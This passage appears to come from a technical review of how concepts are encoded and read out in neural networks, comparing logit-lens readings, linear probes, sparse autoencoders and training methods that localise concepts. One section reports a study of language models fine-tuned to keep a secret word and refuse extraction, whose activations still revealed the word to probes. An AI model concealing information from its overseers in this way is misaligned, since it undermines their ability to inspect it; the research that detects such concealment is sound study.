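| Diagonal | 3 | 2, −2 | 4, −2 | 67%, 0.5% |
| Own unit | 0 | 2, −2 | 1, 1 | 9%, 9% |
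| Own unit | 3 | 2, −2 | 4, −2 | 67%, 0.5% |

Only the output weight matters for the logits. If the output rows rotate together with the activations, every logit stays the same. A logit reading is therefore no better than an L2-penalised probe at detecting whether a concept has its own unit.

In a real model, a direction is unlikely to be at right angles to every row of the output matrix, because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of units. Gemma-2-2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 units. France would change some logits, but perhaps only those of tokens that a researcher wouldn't think to check. The complete set of logits can still hold nearly all the information in the activation. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to run the logit lens backwards, turning logits into an activation vector with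 an approximate inverse of the output matrix.

### Decodable concepts with low logits

To test how often this happens, researchers need a concept that they know the model has learned. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret in a guessing game, with four copies for each of the words "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave". All the copies learned to give hints without saying the word, and half also learned to refuse when a user tried to extract it.

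They recorded activations in five situations: when the copies gave hints, faced attempts to extract the word, thought about it silently, gave a fixed neutral reply, or answered unrelated questions such as sums. They trained an L2-penalised logistic regression to classify the activations by word, with the original model as a sixth class. Its accuracy was at least 98.3% in every situation and at all three layers tested, compared with 16.7% for chance.

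The logit lens test subtracted the original model's average activation at layer 18 from that of each fine-tuned copy, then used the difference to rank the secret word among all 151,936 tokens. When the copies gave hints, the word ranked between 2 and about 1,600. When the stricter copies faced extraction attempts, it ranked between about 38,600 and 144,300, with the worst ranks for "leaf". The median rank with shuffled labels was about 78,900 in this second case, so "leaf" did much worse than chance. This suggests that fine-tuning pushed the activations away from the unembedding row for "leaf", which would make sense for a model that has learned not to say the word.

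The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem because examples from the same copy appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word. Its success on sums makes this plausible. Bersia and Gaintseva point out this problem, but they also found that probes trained on one kind of copy transferred well to other kinds, which recognising individual copies would not explain. The transfer test left out the unrelated questions.

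The probe also chose among only six labels, while the lens ranked the word against the whole vocabulary. A word at rank 1,000 might still have the highest logit of the five candidates, so comparing only those five logits would have been a fairer test of the lens.

Probe and logit readings of a single model can also disagree at some layers. Billa tested Gemma-2-2B on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. In layers 0 to 15, the logit lens never ranked the right answer first. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer.

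Billa attributes much of the gap to nonlinear encoding, partly because a small neural network that adjusted the activation before the output step reached 100% on geography, while the logit lens peaked at 28%. But logistic regression is a linear probe, so its success suggests more simply that the information is linear but not aligned with the right output rows. The probe's success may also come from the wording of the prompt, as much of the ambition probe's did. And 93% is less impressive if the classes were as unequal as in Billa's steering experiments, where always guessing "not the chosen answer" would have been right at least 88% of the time.

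### Which reading tracks the output

In those experiments, Billa tested whether the lens could predict the effects of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. The direction was the weight vector of a mean-difference probe for one chosen answer, and Billa measured how much that answer's probability rose.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, it was only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three models. Some correlation is also built in, because the answer's probability depends on the same output row that the lens uses.

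High probe accuracy was a poor guide to where to steer, because steering had no effect at early layers even though the probe did well there. Tuned-lens accuracy was also a worse guide than logit-lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B. For four of the five kinds of prompt, steering at the layer with the best logit-lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the largest possible effect, while steering at the layer with the best tuned-lens accuracy gave between −2% and 88%. For geography prompts, the layer with the best tuned-lens accuracy was the best place to steer, and steering at the layer with the best logit-lens accuracy had almost no effect. A tuned lens can translate an early direction into the output rows, but the model won't necessarily do the same with a steering vector.

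Lens accuracy doesn't always predict how well steering works either. For the concept of whether a number is odd or even, the lens was right 27% of the time, but steering raised the probability of the answer by only 0.003. The steering direction was poorly aligned with the row for "odd". When Billa applied the output step to the direction itself, "odd" ranked about 13,000th.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines the connection with the output by removing parts of the model's computation. In its example, a neutral report quotes a toxic message, and a model might then predict the harmless word "removed". The logit of "removed" gives little information about whether the model has represented the quote as toxic.

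The study approximated the nonlinear blocks of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, a second network that represents the blocks' computation using a small number of active features. For each of 50 prompts per concept, the study traced which features contributed most to a mean-difference probe's score and which contributed most to the next token's logit. It then removed the features that were in only one of these two sets.

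| Concept | Original probe score | Score without probe-only features | Top tokens changed | Score without logit-only features | Top tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

These results show that the probe score and the next token can depend on different features, but not that the two are independent. Removing the features that both sets shared lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed 38% of top tokens. For truthfulness, the score fell to 2.9 and 67% of top tokens changed. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text use non-overlapping circuits, but that conclusion is too strong given these shared features.

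The selection also favours a clean split between the two targets, because the exclusive sets left out features that mattered a lot for both. The logit-only sets were 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, so some tokens may have changed because removing more features did more damage to the model. Removing equally many random features would test this. The experiment used the logit of whatever token the model predicted next, and using the logit of a word such as "toxic" could have given different results.

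The output rows may be a better starting point than a probe for making a model mention something. Bhalla and colleagues edited the activations of four language models by raising the logit of a chosen token and mapping the logits back to an activation. For simple, concrete concepts, this generally worked better than adding a probe's weights to the activation. They suspect that the probes had learned features that merely correlated with the concepts. But when they also considered how coherent the text was, prompting the models worked better than editing their activations.

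### Comparing the logits of two networks

Bersia and Gaintseva also compared activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. The oracles differed greatly in their logits but hardly at all in how decodable the secret words were. An oracle is a newer way to read a concept through an output, and it doesn't require researchers to choose a token in advance. One oracle was trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, and others were trained on activations from copies with a secret word. Their training was otherwise the same.

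The oracles were given activations from copies that were giving hints. A linear probe on the oracles' own layer 33 activations identified which of the five words was secret with 94.3% accuracy in the original oracle and 93.0% in the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy. But when the activations came from copies trained only to give hints, the median logit-lens rank of "leaf" was 3 in the original oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle, where the other four words ranked between 13 and 47. The probe's 93.0% accuracy is an average over all five words, but even if every error had been on "leaf", it would have identified that word about 65% of the time.

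The difference came partly from the network's middle layers. When the researchers removed the oracles' fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the secret word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in all five oracles trained on copies with a secret word. A large difference in logits can therefore reflect a change in how a network turns a concept into words, with little change in how well a probe can decode the concept.

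The same could happen in a matched pair where only one network has a France unit. If texts about France raise the logit of "France" more in that network, its France signal is stronger or better aligned with the token's row. The three-unit example shows that the unit's location can't be the reason. A likely reason is that the training that created the unit also connected it to the word, so the other network needs the same extra training.

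Researchers should also compare texts about France with other texts within each network, because a unit can change the probability of "France" without carrying any information to the output. In the three-unit example, suppose France has its own unit with an output weight of 0, and that unit's signal grows from 2 to 20. Normalisation then shrinks the other units' contributions, and the probability of "France" rises from 9% to 28%. The rise is the same for both texts, so the probability still doesn't help to tell them apart. Differences in how often the word appeared in the networks' training data can also shift its logit on every text.

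The France unit may still matter even if the two networks have similar logits. It could act through later layers, which direct logit attribution doesn't count, or raise the logits for "Paris" and "French" instead of "France". Researchers fit a tuned lens separately to each network, so it could also hide a difference between the networks by compensating for poor alignment with the output rows.

Logits at the last layer are the most informative about how a network uses a concept, because they determine its output. If the France unit contributes 3 to the "France" logit under direct logit attribution, setting the unit to zero while keeping the normalisation fixed would lower that logit by exactly 3. A probe score has no such direct link to the output. Researchers can compare the logit and the probe as classifiers by calculating the AUROC of each on the same test texts.

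## Localised and distributed readings of the same trained network

Researchers can compare a localised code with a distributed one without training a second network. They can rotate a layer's activations, read one unit instead of all of them, or translate the activations into new coordinates. The network stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from how researchers read it.

### Rotating a layer of an image classifier

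In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activation space of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained on photographs of places such as kitchens and coasts. They wanted to know whether units that seem to detect lamps or bicycle wheels are special, or whether any direction in that space would look just as meaningful. An earlier study had found no difference between individual units and other directions.

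They examined a layer with 256 units. In this kind of network, each unit has an activation at every position in the image, which gives a coarse map of where it responds. The researchers marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this area, $M$, with the area $L$ labelled for each of 1,197 visual concepts. The unit's score for a concept was the overlap divided by the combined area, totalled over the images:

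$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}.$$

They called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector.

After a random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it covers. Yet the network still classifies every image exactly as before if the next layer first reverses the rotation.

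Training had therefore placed many concepts close to the axes, as in the first version of the France layer. But counting as a detector in this sense requires much less than being a dedicated concept unit. If a concept covers 5% of the labelled area and a unit responds to 0.5% of that area, the unit can pass the 0.04 threshold with only 42% of its response on the concept. A unit could also pass the threshold for several concepts, and Bau and colleagues counted only its best match. They did have people check the labels, but only for units that raters had already found interpretable. In this layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels that other people had written.

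### One unit against 4,096

The rotation test counts concepts that lie near an axis, but it doesn't measure how much a decoder gains by reading all the units instead of one. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, measured that gain for sentiment in a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. The network reads text one byte at a time, keeps a running summary in 4,096 units, and predicts the next byte. They trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews without sentiment labels.

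Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the network and fit a logistic regression to the units' final values. When labels were scarce, an L1 penalty worked better than an L2 penalty. Ng had shown that L1 helps when most inputs are irrelevant, so this result suggested that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. When they looked at which units contributed most, they found one that tracked sentiment by itself.

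On film reviews from IMDB, a cut-off on this one unit gave 92.30% accuracy, and a logistic regression on all 4,096 units gave 92.88%. So for sentiment, the network is close to the simulated layer with France on an axis. The effect of adding labels is also consistent with this. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the training set grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues attribute this ceiling to several things, including the change from products to businesses. But we'd also expect a flat curve if a few labels are enough to identify the right unit, because more labels would then add little.

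The network also uses the unit when generating text. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, most of the reviews the network wrote had the matching sentiment.

These accuracies don't show how much information about sentiment the other 4,095 units carry. The sentiment unit might hold the only copy, or it might summarise evidence also spread across the rest of the layer. Training a probe on only the other units could distinguish these cases. If that probe did nearly as well, the layer would contain both a localised and a distributed code for sentiment, and the unit would be convenient for a decoder but not necessary.

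Sentiment is also a favourable case because it affects the wording of almost every review, and in the toy model of superposition the most important concepts got their own dimensions. When Radford and colleagues tested the same network on whether a sentence is subjective, it had no clear advantage over other unsupervised methods.

Sparse probes allow a more systematic search. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied them to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) and, with $k=1$, identified individual neurons that respond to one concept. But a sparse probe picks the units that best predict a concept, even if those units also respond to other things, so a search for dedicated units has to test for selectivity directly. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) did this for every pairing of a neuron and a diagnostic code in TabPFN, the network in which Knauer and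 Rodner had searched for grandmother cells. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had a statistically significant and selective association with a code, and sparse probes missed the most selective pairs.

### New coordinates from a sparse autoencoder

If a concept has a distributed code, researchers can look for new coordinates in which it is localised. A rotation can't supply them under superposition, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might, because it has more coordinates than the layer has units. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. In its simplest form, it converts an activation vector $x$ into a list of features $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

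$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the features' activations, rather than on a probe's weights, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns. Newer versions keep only the few most active features, or set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. A layer with a few thousand units might have an SAE with 16,000 to a million features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at once.

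Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the original layer, so the SAE rewrites an activation as the sum of a few directions. In the toy model, five concepts form a pentagon and only one is present at a time. An SAE with five features can point one at each corner, so each input needs only one active feature. If the features pointed anywhere else, the SAE would have to combine two of them to rebuild a corner, and the penalty would be higher. SAE features therefore tend to resemble dedicated units. Each is off for most inputs, and turning one on for one kind of input often rebuilds the activations with the lowest penalty.

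Nothing in this training refers to France or any other named concept, so researchers still have to find out which feature, if any, corresponds to a given concept. SAE features can't contain information about France that the activations lack, because the activations are the SAE's only input. The features usually contain slightly less information than the activations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) reports that a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B reproduced 93.6% of the variance in the activations for the paper's test sentences.

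An SAE could make a probe easier to fit. If the SAE has a feature for France, a probe that favours few inputs should be able to find it from a handful of labelled texts, even though the network itself has no unit dedicated to France.

### Probing with SAE features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a place is in Italy. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the last token's activation vector at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

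Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe was an L1-penalised logistic regression on $k$ features that a public SAE computed from these activations. The $k$ features were those whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The experiments used $k=16$ and $k=128$, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The SAE probes were compared with five methods that used the raw activations: L2-penalised logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

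Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the average test AUROC changed when they added SAE probes to a set of five ordinary probing methods, which they likened to a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and counted only that method's test AUROC. Selecting by test score would have given the larger set of methods an advantage.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers weren't surprised, since a helpful set of coordinates matters least when data are plentiful. They then made the tasks harder in several ways:

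| What they varied | Range | Comparison | Average gain from SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 2 to 1,024, at 20 sizes | Quiver with and without SAE probes | None |
| Share of positive examples, in training and test data | 5% to 95%, at 19 levels | Quiver with and without SAE probes | None |
| Share of training labels flipped at random | 0% to 50%, at 11 levels | L2 logistic regression against one SAE probe | None |

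They did not use the quiver for flipped labels because the validation labels were wrong too, which could have led to choosing the wrong method. In the other two rows, SAE probes had the best validation scores on as many as 40 tasks at some settings, so they could have improved the results.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the quiver may be slightly unfair to SAE probes. Each extra method is another chance to do well on a small validation set by luck and then do worse on the test set. But the best SAE probe also lost to the best ordinary probe when the researchers compared the two directly. The researchers had also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which slightly favoured the SAEs.

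Two differences may explain why this result departs from the 4,096-unit example, where a dedicated unit gave a large advantage at 100 training examples. That advantage depended on France having exactly one unit, whereas SAE probes improved as $k$ grew, which suggests that the labels in these tasks were spread over many features. Ordinary probes may also have needed fewer examples here than in the simulation, where noise was equal in every direction.

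Some features were narrower than the concept the researchers wanted. One feature identified English texts containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature seems to be a unit for the English phrase, although in English-only tests it looks like a dedicated unit for living rooms. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on altered test texts like these.

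A single feature did better in one comparison, on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote differed from the official label for 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, one SAE feature matched the vote more often than either logistic regression or a 128-feature SAE probe. But a classifier can only be right on those sentences by contradicting its training labels, which favours whichever classifier fits those labels least closely. All the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

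Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues, who found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text, and did the same for each raw unit in the ordinary probe. But taking the highest value of each coordinate only makes sense if the coordinates mean something. The highest value of a France feature indicates whether France came up anywhere in the text. In the residual stream, however, France may lie along a direction that combines several units, and taking each unit's highest value mixes values from different tokens that have little to do with each other.

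When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also trained a probe on the raw activations that learns which tokens to attend to. So a localised code has a practical advantage here, because a very simple way of combining tokens works on it, but a somewhat better probe gets most of the same benefit from the raw activations.

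Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for SAE probes, on safety-related tasks. Their probes used every SAE feature, reduced to on or off, and combined several tokens, but the ordinary probes they compared them with read only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from reducing features to on or off. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones did better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. These results don't rule out that a future SAE could help, but its designers would need to show that it beats a well-fitted logistic regression.

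### Why SAE features can separate concepts better without helping a probe

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They tested Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets in which each text or word belongs to one of several classes, and found that SAE features separate concepts much better than raw units do.

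Their measure takes one unit at a time. Let $f_1,\ldots,f_c$ be the distributions of the unit's activation for each of $c$ classes, let $\bar{f}$ be their average, and let $H$ be entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{f})-\frac{1}{c}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 c}}.$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every class, and 1 if no two classes ever produce the same activation. The layer's separability is the average of $D$ over all its units.

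| Dataset (Gemma-2-2B) | Raw units | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| News topics, 4 classes | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions, 6 classes | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Parts of speech, 4 classes | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities, 7 classes | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

This is consistent with the probing results, because a probe reads the whole vector. In the simulation with France spread evenly over 4,096 units, the layer's separability would be very low, although a mean-difference probe did well with enough examples. If researchers moved such a code onto a few features, separability could rise a great deal while the best possible probe performed no better.

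The average isn't even a reliable sign of a dedicated unit. In the original two-unit layer, with "about France" and "not about France" as the classes and the four kinds of text equally common, the scores are:

| France's direction | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Separability | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an axis | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| On the diagonal | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |

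Spreading France from its own unit across two units raises the average separability, because both units then carry some information about it. If one of 4,096 units identified France perfectly and the rest carried no information about it, the layer's average would be about 0.0002. A high average therefore means that most units or features respond differently to different classes, but it doesn't show that each concept has its own unit.

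One scoring rule may also favour SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the top score of 1 if all its activations come from a single class. Raw units in the residual stream are almost never exactly zero, so the rule would rarely apply to them. It could often apply to sparse features, including some that are active on only a few examples.

In an earlier version of the study, by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), separability usually rose as SAEs became sparser, but the model's performance on the classification tasks usually fell because fewer active features made the activations harder to reconstruct. On a set of film review sentences, however, reducing the average number of active features from 116 to 55 lowered separability by 18%.

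The SAE features had a clearer advantage for removing a concept. In the 2026 version, Fereidouni and colleagues weakened the activations associated with one class and compared the loss of accuracy on that class with the loss on the others. Their own method weakens an activation more when it is more typical of the target class. This had a more targeted effect on SAE features than on raw units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant units to zero instead, the effect was more targeted on SAE features in only 19 of 40. Localised coordinates may therefore be more useful for editing a concept than for decoding it, at least with a careful editing method.

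### Finding the feature for a known concept

Researchers can find an SAE feature to use as a detector by reading the descriptions that another language model has written for each feature, or by using labelled examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tried both methods for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They drew the concepts from the feature descriptions, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it.

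A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The test set included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

| Method | What it reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe | All units | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | All units | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training labels | One feature | 0.917 |
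| Logistic regression on word counts | The text itself | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | One feature | 0.695 |

The low score in the last row is mostly due to the descriptions, since another feature from the same SAE did far better when the researchers chose it with labels. Wu and colleagues say that automatic descriptions tend to cover individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found, for example, a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

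The best single feature, chosen using labels, came within 0.025 of the mean-difference probe. The remaining gap is probably due more to the feature capturing most but not all of the concept than to the difficulty of searching through so many features. With 72 positive and 72 negative examples, even the best of 16,000 features unrelated to the concept would rarely score above 0.7 by luck. All of these scores should be treated with caution, because word counts did nearly as well as the feature without using the network. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% were positive, the ranking of the methods changed little.

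Mueller and colleagues could check more cleanly whether one feature captures a concept, because they generated their sentences from a grammar and so knew every label exactly. The sentences varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, they found the SAE feature that correlated best with it and compared that correlation with that of a linear probe's output.

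The probes did substantially better than the SAE unless two concepts in the training data were almost perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for anyone who already knows which concept to look for. But as in the sentiment study, the probe could combine every unit while the SAE had to rely on one feature, so some of the gap reflects how concentrated the code was.

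In their other measurements, most SAE features were informative about only one of the four concepts, which was not true of the networks' original units. But each concept was spread over many features, so a single feature missed some of the information, and a sparse probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving. In this report's terms, the SAEs gave each concept something closer to a small dedicated block than a dedicated unit. That helps explain why Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with 128 features than with 16, and why the separability of individual features is a poor guide to how well a probe will do. With only four concepts in the test, a feature could more easily be informative about just one, and a longer list might have revealed more overlap.

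A feature that tracked one concept did not necessarily control only that concept. When Mueller and colleagues amplified the best feature for one concept in Gemma-2-2B, using the simplest kind of SAE, the intended change was on average about a quarter the size of the combined changes in the other concepts. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the features they chose using labels were much better at detecting concepts than those they chose by description, but slightly worse at steering the model.

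### What a fixed network leaves out

In all these comparisons, training had fixed the strength of the France signal and its overlap with other concepts before anyone chose how to read them. A network trained with a dedicated France unit could differ in both. The unit might prevent the interference that superposition causes between France and other concepts, which would make France easier to decode even with a probe that doesn't depend on the axes. It might also leave less room for other concepts, making them harder to decode. Adding an SAE to a trained network can't produce either effect, because it doesn't change the network's own activations.

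The rest of the network doesn't adapt to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Later layers keep using the original activations, whereas they can learn to rely on a dedicated unit for France if it is present throughout training. Bau and colleagues compared networks with different architectures and training tasks and found different numbers of detectors, but those networks differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of having dedicated units.

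Kantamneni and colleagues also note that their SAE features are imperfect guesses at the concepts a network uses, so the lack of a gain could be due to the SAEs. They suggest repeating the test on small models trained on board games, where researchers know what the true features should be, though they add that even the true features might help a probe only mildly. Building concept units into a network during training avoids having to guess where a concept is, but it changes the network that researchers then have to compare.

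## Training methods that move a concept onto a chosen unit

Researchers can give a network dedicated concept units without changing its architecture, either by adding a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or by controlling which weights each example can update. The same network trained without the change serves as a control. But in most of these experiments, researchers measured the whole network's performance or the effect of removing the unit. They rarely trained the same probe on both networks, so the results provide less evidence about decodability than the designs would allow.

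### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the class selectivity of nearly every unit in an image classifier at once. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean for the other classes, the unit's selectivity index is

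$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They averaged it over the units in each layer and then over the layers to get $\mu_{SI}$, and trained the networks to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{class}}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity, a negative one penalises it, and networks with $\alpha=0$ are the controls. The average left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify anything. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 copies from different random starting points.

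The control version of ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, had an average index of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. With $\alpha=-1$, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With $\alpha=-3$, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as the control's. In two other networks, trained on the CIFAR10 photographs, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy but reduced it only slightly. In one of them, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward reduced accuracy somewhat, and at $\alpha=5$ it fell to about 25%.

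These accuracies are a limited measure of decodability. The output layer of such a classifier is a linear readout of the last hidden layer, so a new linear probe on that layer would probably score about the same. But the rest of the network can adapt to the output layer because they train together, and the output layer's accuracy is little evidence of how decodable the classes are in earlier layers.

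A network could also satisfy the penalty without affecting linear readouts by rotating its code, as when France moves from an axis to the diagonal. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations, and found that penalised networks differed more from the controls than from one another. They also searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum generally fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty did more than rotate the code. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. The classes there may have only moved off the axes, which would help explain why the output layer could still decode them.

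The harm from rewarding selectivity is weak evidence against dedicated concept units. The reward pushes every unit in every convolutional layer to respond more strongly to some class than to others. This includes early units that might otherwise detect edges or textures useful for many classes. The reward also doesn't specify the class, so many units could become selective for the same one. A network that dedicates one of its 4,096 units to France would still have 4,095 units for everything else.

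The networks were also far from having dedicated units to begin with. An index of 0.35 means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others on average, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times as strongly. The improvement in ResNet18 therefore came from making mildly selective units less selective.

### Choosing where a concept is learned

Gradient routing instead lets researchers name both the concept and the units. Training normally works by calculating a gradient, which says how each weight should change to reduce the loss on an example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of that gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, a layer with activations $a$ passes on

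$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\text{stop}(a),$$

where $m$ has a 1 or 0 for each unit and $\odot$ multiplies the lists unit by unit. The function $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The network's output is therefore the same as without the mask, but an example can only change the weights leading into a unit if that unit's mask is 1.

In the two-unit layer, a researcher could use the mask (1, 0) for texts about France and (1, 1) for all others. Training on texts about France would then change unit 1 but not unit 2. This encourages unit 1 to become a dedicated France unit but doesn't guarantee it, because unit 2 can still respond to France through what it learned from other texts, and unit 1 can also learn other concepts.

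Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 units. They routed digits 0–4 to the top 16 units and digits 5–9 to the bottom 16. They also added an L1 penalty on the units' activations and a penalty on correlations between the two halves.

To check the split, they trained a new decoder on each half to reconstruct all ten digits, without letting this training affect the 32 units. The table gives the average error per pixel for the decoder trained on the bottom half, which was meant to contain no information about digits 0–4.

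| How they trained the autoencoder | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Digits 5–9 only, with an L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first two rows are close to a matched pair, since only routing differs. Routing made digits 0–4 much harder to reconstruct from the bottom half of the units and made digits 5–9 easier. This tests decodability because the decoder was new and could use nonlinear patterns. But the decoder read only half of the units, so the result shows that routing moved the information, not whether the digits became easier or harder to decode overall. Testing that would require comparing new decoders trained on all 32 units of both networks.

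Routing produced a split only with the penalties. Without them, the bottom half failed to reconstruct either group of digits, including the one it was supposed to represent. When the autoencoder was trained only on digits 5–9, an L1 penalty produced much of the split even without routing. Without a penalty, that autoencoder made digits 0–4 as easy to reconstruct as digits 5–9, so high decodability doesn't show that a network had any training on the concept.

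The bottom half must still carry some information about digits 0–4, because it differs between those digits and 5–9. The new decoder produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4 but reproduced the digits from 5 to 9. A probe trained on the bottom half to detect whether a digit is between 0 and 4 would probably do well, even if another probe couldn't tell a 2 from a 3.

Cloud and colleagues repeated the split on an image classifier with 100 classes, routing 50 to each half of its last convolutional layer. New classifiers trained on each half showed a strong separation, but the whole network was significantly less accurate than one trained without routing or the L1 penalty. Brief further tests suggested that routing caused the drop in accuracy. Rewarding class selectivity also reduced accuracy. The researchers expect similar trouble in giving many concepts their own places in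 a language model.

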